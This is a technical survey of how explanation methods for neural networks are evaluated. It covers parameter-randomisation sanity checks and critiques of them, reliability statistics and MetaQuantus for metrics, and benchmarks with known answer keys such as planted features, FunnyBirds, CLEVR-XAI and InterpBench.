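Guided backpropagation is gradient saliency, except that on the way back through the network it sets negative values to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged). It failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed.

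The outlines can survive for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel by its gradient, so the picture shows through even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues found another reason in a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the heatmap traces edges even if the filter is random.

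Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation and did not intend it as a verdict on existing methods. But they also said that one can safely reject a method that ignores something the task depends on, and the test soon became a gatekeeping criterion. For example, one 2019 paper was titled *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*.

### Why a method can fail without ignoring the model

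In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to a workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They considered only integrated gradients on MNIST and attributed the reported insensitivity to two choices in the analysis. The first was a black baseline. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value matches the baseline, so nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image scores zero whatever the network. The second was dropping the signs of the scores, which left the black pixels tied for the lowest rank in both heatmaps. Shared ties alone can produce a high rank correlation. If 80% of the pixels are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.98.

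When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by the input, because multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to zero, even with the black pixels included.

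The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations and finds the same fall, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. Integrated gradients does respond to the parameters, but it is less clear whether a viewer would notice. Sundararajan and Taly accept that displaying attributions needs more work, since people look at the picture rather than the scores.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it as well, so two similar heatmaps could both be correct. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the model learns and which images the evaluator uses. Their correction considers several tasks t for the same image x:

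$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here S is the heatmap, M_t is the model trained on task t, and M′ is the random model. If Λ is not zero, the choice of model affects the heatmap.

They then designed tasks in which the correct heatmap for a trained model would differ from that for a random one. In one task, the model had to detect whether someone had deleted the lower half of a digit. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained model but both photographs for the random one. Gradient saliency did the same, so both methods passed.

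The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, but it is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation's heatmaps do not depend on the model. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use the method on ordinary photographs. For those images, the heatmap hardly changed however much of the network was random, so even a correct heatmap could not show whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

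In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the parameter randomisation test also conflicts with removal tests. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradient saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. Under parameter randomisation, the three gradient-based methods had done better than guided backpropagation.

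They attribute part of the conflict to SSIM. For two heatmap patches A and B, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, so the factor is about 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each heatmap leaves the covariance alone but doubles the variances, which halves the factor to 0.3. The method now seems twice as sensitive to the parameters, although it has only become noisier. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps the methods that use them.

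The order of randomisation is also a problem. When the top layers are random and the lower ones intact, the model is a random function g applied to trained features φ(x). If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither can g(φ(x)), so a faithful method has to give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. The paper proves that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights.

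Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, and its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP heatmap also changed very little, which was correct because the model had barely changed. A method that produced a completely different heatmap would have been less faithful.

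Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should respond to the parameters, but they argue that the similarity score supports only a yes-or-no answer and cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right even if we don't trust their removal test, which they admit has flaws. The conflict between the two tests shows only that they measure different things, not that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method.

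### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, responded with two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Both avoid leaving trained lower layers beneath random upper ones. Smooth MPRT randomises layers starting from the input end, and Efficient MPRT tests only the fully randomised network.

Smooth MPRT also averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This removes some of the noise that lowers SSIM and so makes a method look better. As expected, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, but guided backpropagation's barely changed. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either the averaging left much of the noise, or noise explains only a small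 part of the gap. The averaging also changes the method being tested, turning gradient saliency into SmoothGrad.

Efficient MPRT does not compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each heatmap into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the trained model's explanation and ê is the random model's. A random network's output has higher entropy, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful heatmap to become more disordered too. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was best on all of them. One weakness is that a histogram ignores pixel positions. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from one object to another without changing its values, the method would score zero even though its heatmap had clearly changed.

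### What passing shows

Passing a weight randomisation test shows that an explanation depends on the model's parameters, but not that it describes them correctly. Suppose a faulty method explains the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by giving w₂ as the score of x₁ and w₁ as the score of x₂. Randomising the weights changes this explanation just as much as it changes the correct one, so the faulty method passes.

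Passing the randomisation test is also common. In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that did not modify the gradients during backpropagation responded to randomisation. Researchers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its image classifier's heatmaps changed greatly after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result rules out a heatmap that ignores the model, such as an edge detector's, but many wrong heatmaps would also have passed.

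A failure can tell the evaluator more, but only after some checks:

- Did the model's output on these images actually change? Skip connections can preserve it.
- Did the comparison keep the signs of the scores and leave out pixels that are zero by construction?
- Would a correct explanation of the random model look different? On images with a single object, it might not.

If the answer to all three questions is yes and the explanation does not change, it is useless for finding out what the model learned.

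The same control works for tools that describe the inside of a language model, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers who rate these features as meaningful can repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the copy's features get similar ratings, high ratings are not evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. The ratings might instead come from regularities in the text or from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues similarly point out that an image network with random parameters already produces non-trivial representations of its input.

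### Reliability statistics for metrics

Parameter randomisation tests explanation methods, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues designed corresponding tests for metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used the reliability statistics from psychological testing mentioned earlier. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and applied the metrics to the dataset's 10,000 test images. They compared four explanation methods (gradient saliency, gradient × input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP) and included an edge detector as a control.

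The main metric was a reversed deletion score, which measured the average fall in the model's confidence over up to 100 deletions from the image's 1,024 pixels. It should be large when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and small when the least relevant are. Another metric, called faithfulness, correlates each pixel's relevance score with the fall in confidence from changing that pixel alone. Deleted pixels were replaced with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

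Krippendorff's α measures how consistently a metric ranks the explanation methods across different images. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat rankings with an α below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
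|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65. The highest is 0.48, and part of that agreement arises because the metric consistently ranks the edge detector low across images, which is little evidence of how well it distinguishes between genuine explanation methods.

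A low α means that the method with the best average score may not be the best for the next image, which matters to anyone who acts on a single explanation. The averages can still be precise, and with 10,000 images they had very narrow confidence intervals. A low α also doesn't prove that the metric is noisy, because different methods might really be better on different images. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model, the method and the metric.

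Their results on agreement between metrics are more worrying. Deleting the least relevant pixels first ranked the explanation methods in almost the reverse order of deleting the most relevant first. The edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, was among the best methods in the least-relevant-first test. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, so the test replaces those pixels first, which removes little information the network uses.

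For SHAP, the two deletion scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so the images on which SHAP looked good in the first test tended to be those on which it looked bad in the second. A likely reason is that deleting almost any pixels from some images lowers the model's confidence. In that case, both scores partly measure the image and not the explanation.

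Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an example from one model and advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks and treats reliability as necessary for validity.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, extended this approach into a general procedure and a software library, MetaQuantus. In an evaluation, a model makes a prediction, a method explains it, and a metric scores the explanation. They point out that nobody can check the metric's validity directly, because the explanation has no label and so its score has no correct value to compare with.

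What an evaluator can do is disturb the parts of the chain that are checkable, the input and the model, and watch how the score responds. Hedström and colleagues define two ways for a metric to fail:

- Lack of noise resilience: the score or the ranking of methods changes after a minor disturbance, one that leaves the predicted class the same.
- Lack of adversary reactivity: the score does not respond to a disruptive disturbance, one that changes the predicted class.

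The procedure runs as follows:

1. Disturb the input by adding random noise to it, or the model by multiplying its weights by random numbers. For images, the suggested noise lies between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one.
2. Recompute the explanations and their scores, and repeat this several times (five in the main experiments).
3. Compare the original and new scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a p-value for the difference between them. The average p-value is the intra-consistency, IAC. It should be high after minor disturbances and low after disruptive ones, so the procedure uses 1 − IAC for the latter.
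4. Compute the inter-consistency, IEC. After minor disturbances, this is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank. After disruptive ones, it is the share of scores that get worse.
5. Average the four results to get the meta-consistency score, MC.

$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(\mathrm{IAC}_{\mathrm{NR}} + (1-\mathrm{IAC}_{\mathrm{AR}}) + \mathrm{IEC}_{\mathrm{NR}} + \mathrm{IEC}_{\mathrm{AR}}\bigr)$$

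NR stands for noise resilience and AR for adversary reactivity. For pixel flipping on ImageNet with disturbed weights, the four terms were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, and their mean was 0.774.

The table shows the ImageNet results for ten metrics, averaged over disturbances of the input and of the model.

| Property | Metric | Ranks kept after minor disturbance | Scores worse after disruption | MC |
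|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Randomisation | Parameter randomisation | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Randomisation | Random logit | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
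| Complexity | Complexity (entropy) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Localisation | Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Faithfulness correlation did worst. In the ImageNet experiment, which compared three explanation methods, 34% of the ranks it gave them stayed the same after a disturbance too small to change the prediction. Shuffling three methods at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so the metric did no better than chance.

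The pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, has the opposite weakness. Its rankings were stable, but only 11% of its scores got worse after disruption. Hedström and colleagues suggest that almost any heatmap will score well when the object fills much of the image, and they obtained higher reactivity on a dataset with smaller objects. The pointing game also did badly on two transformer networks, so the weakness is not specific to one architecture.

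The individual terms are more informative than the overall score, which averages them. If a minor disturbance changes a metric's scores only at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Many sound metrics will therefore get about 0.5 on this term instead of the ideal 1, and 15 of the 20 ImageNet results for it lie between 0.45 and 0.59. The p-value also depends on the number of test images, because with enough of them even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

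### How a reliable metric can measure the wrong thing

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. For example, a metric could do well in MetaQuantus without measuring anything about explanations if it ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence in the class it first predicted. Minor disturbances would hardly affect the score, disruptive ones would usually lower it, and every explanation method would always tie.

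The procedure could also penalise a valid metric. A good explanation method should describe a disrupted model as accurately as the original, so a valid measure of faithfulness need not fall just because the weights changed. Adversary reactivity, however, gives higher scores to metrics that fall. This makes more sense for localisation than for faithfulness, because disrupting the model should scatter the heatmap.

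Parameter randomisation illustrates the gap between reliability and validity. Its MC was almost the highest of the ten, yet Binder and colleagues object to what its similarity score measures. A metric can be reliable while consistently rewarding noisy heatmaps, and repeating it won't reveal the mistake.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in metrics for uncertainty attributions, a newer type of explanation that scores how much each feature contributes to a model's uncertainty about its prediction. To compute these attributions, they ran a network many times with random parts switched off, explained each prediction, and took the variance of each feature's scores. They applied checks like those of Tomsett and colleagues to eight metrics, using a table of wine measurements and MNIST.

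For most metrics, samples that scored well with one attribution method did not reliably score well with another, with correlations below 0.5. The ranking of the methods was often more stable across samples. For one version of a new metric, uncertainty conveyance similarity, the average correlation between rankings on different samples was 0.86 on the wine data and 0.85 on MNIST, making it among the most reliable of the eight metrics by this standard.

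Schiller and colleagues use this metric to measure conveyance, their term for how reliably uncertainty in the model or data shows up in the attributions. Their second metric for conveyance checks whether a feature rises in the ranking when it is made abnormal. Scores on the two metrics were almost uncorrelated. For integrated gradients on MNIST, with random connections switched off, the first metric gave 0.992 out of a possible 1, while the second gave −0.327, meaning the altered pixels moved down the ranking on average.

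The high score may arise because the first metric compares an attribution with a mathematical approximation derived from the same explanation method. A method that behaves almost linearly will match its own approximation even if it highlights the wrong features. The second metric also has a weakness, because inverting a patch of an image does not necessarily make the model less certain. Reliability statistics cannot show which metric is right, because that requires examples in which the source of the uncertainty is known.

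## Building tests in which the right explanation is known

Evaluators can create examples for which the right explanation is known. They can generate artificial data in which only certain features carry information, add a feature to real data and make it the only way to get the right answer, or build a model whose computation they already know. Each approach gives them a list of the features that a correct explanation should include.

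The answer key describes what the designer intended the model to use, which may not be what it does use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and trained a network on them to 100% training accuracy. The network used only the objects at the edge. If the key had included the central objects, a faithful explanation would have scored lower for leaving them out. A test with a known answer therefore needs separate evidence that the model follows the key.

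### A planted word and a coin toss

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) force the model to use a planted feature by randomising the labels first. To try this on film reviews, one could discard the original labels and toss a coin to choose a new label for each review, then insert the word "ladder" at two random places if the label is positive, or "teapot" if it is negative. Nothing else in the text is related to the new labels, so a classifier that ignores the planted words would, on average, get half of the test reviews right.

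Suppose that "The plot drags but the two leads are a joy" gets a negative label and the word "teapot" is planted in it twice, giving "The teapot plot drags but the two leads teapot are a joy". An explanation method scores all 12 words. Precision is the share of the two highest-scoring words that are planted.

| Method | Two highest-scoring words | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | teapot, teapot | 1 |
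| B | teapot, drags | 0.5 |
| C | drags, joy | 0 |

A random ranking would average 2/12, or about 0.17. Method C's answer is wrong if the classifier is nearly always right, because neither word helps to predict a coin toss, though a reader might find that answer the most sensible.

The first check on the answer key is the classifier's accuracy. If the evaluator keeps each original label with probability r and flips it otherwise, a two-class model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r). It could still do better by luck. On N test examples, its chance of reaching an accuracy of p or more is at most

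$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With r = 0.5, the probability of scoring at least 60 out of 100 is about 3%, while that of scoring at least 600 out of 1,000 is less than one in a billion. An accuracy of 60% would show only that the classifier makes some use of the planted words, whereas near-perfect accuracy shows that it relies on them almost entirely.

Accuracy does not show how the classifier uses the words, so a careful evaluator would also edit the test reviews:

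- Swap "teapot" for "ladder". The prediction should flip.
- Delete both planted words. Confidence should fall to about 50%. If the classifier stays confidently negative, it has probably learned that "ladder" means positive and that everything else is negative. No word in a negative review then supports the verdict, and low precision is not the explanation method's fault.
- Delete one copy. If nothing changes, one copy is enough, and method B may have lost marks for naming only one.

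These edits produce texts unlike the training data unless some training reviews contain one planted word or none. Assigning random labels to the reviews without planted words also makes the classifier less likely to treat a missing word as evidence.

Zhou and colleagues account for missing features by counting every part of the input that the alteration could have changed, in either class, as part of the right explanation. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may call an image negative because the top has no watermark, so an explanation that highlights the top can be correct.

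### Planted artefacts in photographs and reviews

In their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species with random labels. They altered only the positive images, using a blur, a change in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so a correct heatmap should put nearly all its importance inside the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but a random heatmap would have scored 40% because the altered regions covered 40% of the image on average. None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP found watermarks more easily when they were more visible, although people need the most help with the ones they can't easily see.

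For text, they gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its total attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. This classifier mixes each word with its context before the attention layer, which may be why the weights reflect the importance of individual words so poorly. Models that select a rationale and classify from it alone did much better, and nearly all picked out the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, where only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, the rationales sometimes included useless articles from the other half.

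If researchers plant a feature without randomising the labels, they can be wrong about which explanations are correct. In a 2020 benchmark, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. They assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, because the model could classify accurately from the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been right.

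Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly measured how much a model relied on an artefact. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. After training, they took artefact-free images that the model assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they classed the model as relying on the artefact. They also trained control models, for which fewer than 10% of images switched for any artefact and any class.

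The controls matter a great deal. The table shows how similar heatmaps of tagged images were to a map that highlights only the tag. Similarity is measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Method | X-rays of hands: model relies on tag | X-rays of hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
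| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, three of the four methods highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and gradient saliency highlighted it slightly more when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore very weak evidence that the dog classifier uses it. Without the second and fourth columns, all four methods would seem to detect the tag reasonably well. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blur.

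This answer key is also correct only if nothing except the tag affects the prediction, whereas the 85% threshold shows only that adding the tag is usually enough to change it. A model could respond strongly to the tag and still use the bones. SSIM also penalises noisy heatmaps, so the table's comparisons between methods are less trustworthy than its comparisons between models for the same method.

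Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods help only when the user already suspects the artefact and can look at images that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for when the user does not know the artefact, and argues that some explanation methods may be effective in that case.

### Artificial images

With artificial data, the designer controls the whole input instead of one planted feature. Wilming and colleagues built their suppressor benchmark from images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three components, which they first scaled to the same overall size:

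$$\text{image} = \lambda\,yA + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,(rD + E)$$

Here y is the class (+1 or −1), A is a fixed signal pattern, D is a fixed disturbance pattern whose strength r varies at random, E is noise, and λ sets the strength of the signal. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left of the image, and the disturbance occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper-right pixels are therefore suppressors. The answer key contains only the signal pixels.

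Each method's score was the probability that it gave a signal pixel higher importance than a pixel outside the signal. On 100 datasets with no signal at all, every method scored about 0.5, as it should. With a signal strong enough for near-perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6, while the pattern method came close to 1.

The pattern method was almost certain to do well on this test, because with enough data it recovers A, which defines the answer key. LIME lost points partly because it correctly showed that the classifier uses the upper-right pixels. The key is therefore correct only for claims about the data, not for claims about the model. PatternNet, a version of the pattern method for neural networks, also scored near the top, but its heatmaps for single images looked like its average heatmap and barely resembled the images themselves.

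Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the idea to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, which turns background pixels near the shape into suppressors. There are four tasks:

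- The T appears in one corner or the L in the opposite corner, added to the background.
- The same shapes appear in the same places, but multiply the background instead.
- A T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- Both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods on up to three types of model, with 40,000 images per dataset. No method was best overall, and most did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector that never sees the model beat nearly all of them in the last two tasks. This is a bad result for methods that have access to the model, even though part of the edge detector's success probably comes from the images. A sharp shape stands out against a smooth background,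 and Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in the rotation task are unusually easy to see.

Models with similar accuracy could also have very different explanation scores, perhaps because the explanation methods work better on some models or because the models use different pixels. Clark and colleagues accepted any model with at least 80% test accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show which parts of a shape a model uses. A network might recognise a T from one corner, for example. One of their metrics allows for this by measuring the share of total importance that falls inside the shape, so it doesn't penalise an explanation for highlighting only part of the shape.

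The matching task has the same problem as the earlier example of two coin flips, because no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues say that their set of important pixels agrees with a definition based on statistical association, but that definition would leave the key for this task empty.

In a third benchmark, the correct explanation depends on a question about the image. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 scenes with three to ten objects each. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct explanation is the set of pixels showing that sphere. Their network answered 98.2% of simple questions like this one correctly. On average, LRP assigned 85% of importance to the right object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients and 49% for gradient saliency.

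These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same questions and answer key. Integrated gradients scored 27% with a black baseline, the usual default. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* similarly tuned its methods to one of the XAI-TRIS metrics before comparing them on those images. Someone applying the methods to an ordinary model has no answer key to tune against.

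Arras and colleagues checked whether the network looks at the object in the question by repeating the test with questions about colour, which a model can answer only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, and they took this as validation of the key. This reasoning is partly circular because it relies on the heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to judge. A more direct check would be to recolour the target object, then the others, and record when the network's answer changes. More complex questions have no unique key. If the question is how many objects stand to the left of a grey cube, the key could contain the cube alone or the counted objects as well, so the benchmark provides several keys.

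### Measuring the answer key on the model

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) depends less on the designer's intentions because it measures how each part of an image affects the model. The dataset contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each species with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. An evaluator can remove a part, such as the beak, render the same scene again and record how far the model's score for the species falls. An explanation does well if it ranks the five parts in the same order as these falls. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not out of distribution.

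They also removed background objects one at a time and counted how many made little difference (a drop of less than 5% in the class score). This check identifies models that respond to everything in the picture. For these models, a heatmap covering the whole image would be correct.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any model. Most methods found the important areas fairly well, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network architecture to another.

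If a bird's beak and tail are each enough for the model to identify the species, removing either one alone won't change the answer, so a test that removes single parts will make both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking test assumes the model handles each part separately. Removing pairs of parts would reveal some of these cases, and five parts give only 32 combinations to render.

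In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) similarly use the model's behaviour to test written explanations. They point out that a language model can often guess a classifier's output on a familiar table of data without knowing anything about the classifier, so a good score there may reflect knowledge of the task. They therefore trained three players of the survival game Crafter with different rewards: one for finding diamonds, one for hoarding items, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. One language model explains a player's decision, and a second uses the explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered situations. The evaluator then runs the player in those situations to check the predictions.

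Across 41 scenarios, a language model's explanations led to correct predictions 14% to 18% of the time when it wrote them without testing its claims on the player, although they scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency. The figure rose to 46% when the system first tested its claims by querying the player. The correct answers come from running the player, so the test works even if the rewards failed to produce the intended preferences. However, each explanation is tested on a different set of predictions, and the predictions may be easier for an explanation that makes simple claims.

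### Networks with a known computation

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they don't have to work out what it learned. For their main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer image network so that it counts the pixels of each colour on a list and reports the most common colour. Every pixel of a listed colour has the same effect on the count. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer, and pixels of the other listed colours weigh against it.

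They passed a method if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5:

- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when it had to distinguish pixels that supported the answer from pixels that counted against it.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into patches.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the image's actual background colour, a very dark grey.

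The answer key compares each pixel with the background colour, so the last result is partly another case where the choice of baseline changes the question being answered. An ordinary photograph has no such background colour to use as a baseline, so the failure matters in practice even if the method is not the only cause.

Zhang and colleagues also used their networks to test metrics. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that behaves unpredictably on them, as a trained network might. They then ranked the explanation methods by each metric and compared each ranking with the one from the answer key. The table shows the rank correlations. Sensitivity-N is related to faithfulness correlation.

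| Metric | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Reliability statistics cannot provide this kind of outside evidence about validity. On the second network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. Even on the well-behaved network, insertion was a mediocre guide to the correct ranking.

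In mechanistic interpretability, the explanation of a language model's behaviour is often a circuit, the set of internal components that carry out a task. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the circuit is known in advance. But most of the weights in such a network are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained one.

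Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train a new transformer to copy the known circuit. The training method uses swaps:

1. Run the network on one input, but replace the activity of one component with its activity on another input.
2. Make the same swap in the known circuit.
3. If the component belongs to the circuit, train the network to give the same output as the circuit does after the swap.
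4. If the component does not belong to the circuit, train the network so that the swap leaves the correct output unchanged.

Without the fourth step, which they added, a network can pass every test of its circuit components while other components also affect the output, which makes the answer key incomplete. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The collection now has 86 networks, including one with a simplified version of a circuit found in the language model GPT-2.

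They used the 16 main networks to compare five settings of automatic circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits people had worked out by hand were much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, did poorly in its plain form but came close to ACDC when combined with integrated gradients.

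The answer key holds only for the kinds of inputs used in training. A component outside the circuit may also add a constant to the output, which swapping its activity between inputs would not reveal. A circuit-finding method that sets components to zero could then flag that component and be marked wrong. Each network performs only one small task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves too few features for a realistic test of sparse autoencoders.

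### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

The main objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are too simple. One watermark or one inserted word determines the model's output, while a model trained on real X-rays may combine hundreds of weak cues. A method could find the watermark and still misdescribe the X-ray model. Zhang and colleagues admit that their hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Hesse and colleagues admit that their birds do not fully resemble natural photographs.

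Results from the planted tests give reason to take the objection seriously. The methods that Zhou and colleagues tried worked better on some artefacts than on others, and those that Adebayo and colleagues studied could highlight a tag but not reliably detect a blur. If results don't carry over from a tag to a blur in the same X-rays, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to an unknown mechanism. We would not choose between two reasonable methods based on one planted test.

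The usual reply is that a method's failure on such a test is still informative. Zhang and colleagues argue formally that if someone claims a method is faithful for every model in some class, a single model in that class where it fails refutes the claim, while no number of successes proves it. If a method cannot find the only word that matters, we have no obvious reason to trust it when the evidence is spread over a whole page.

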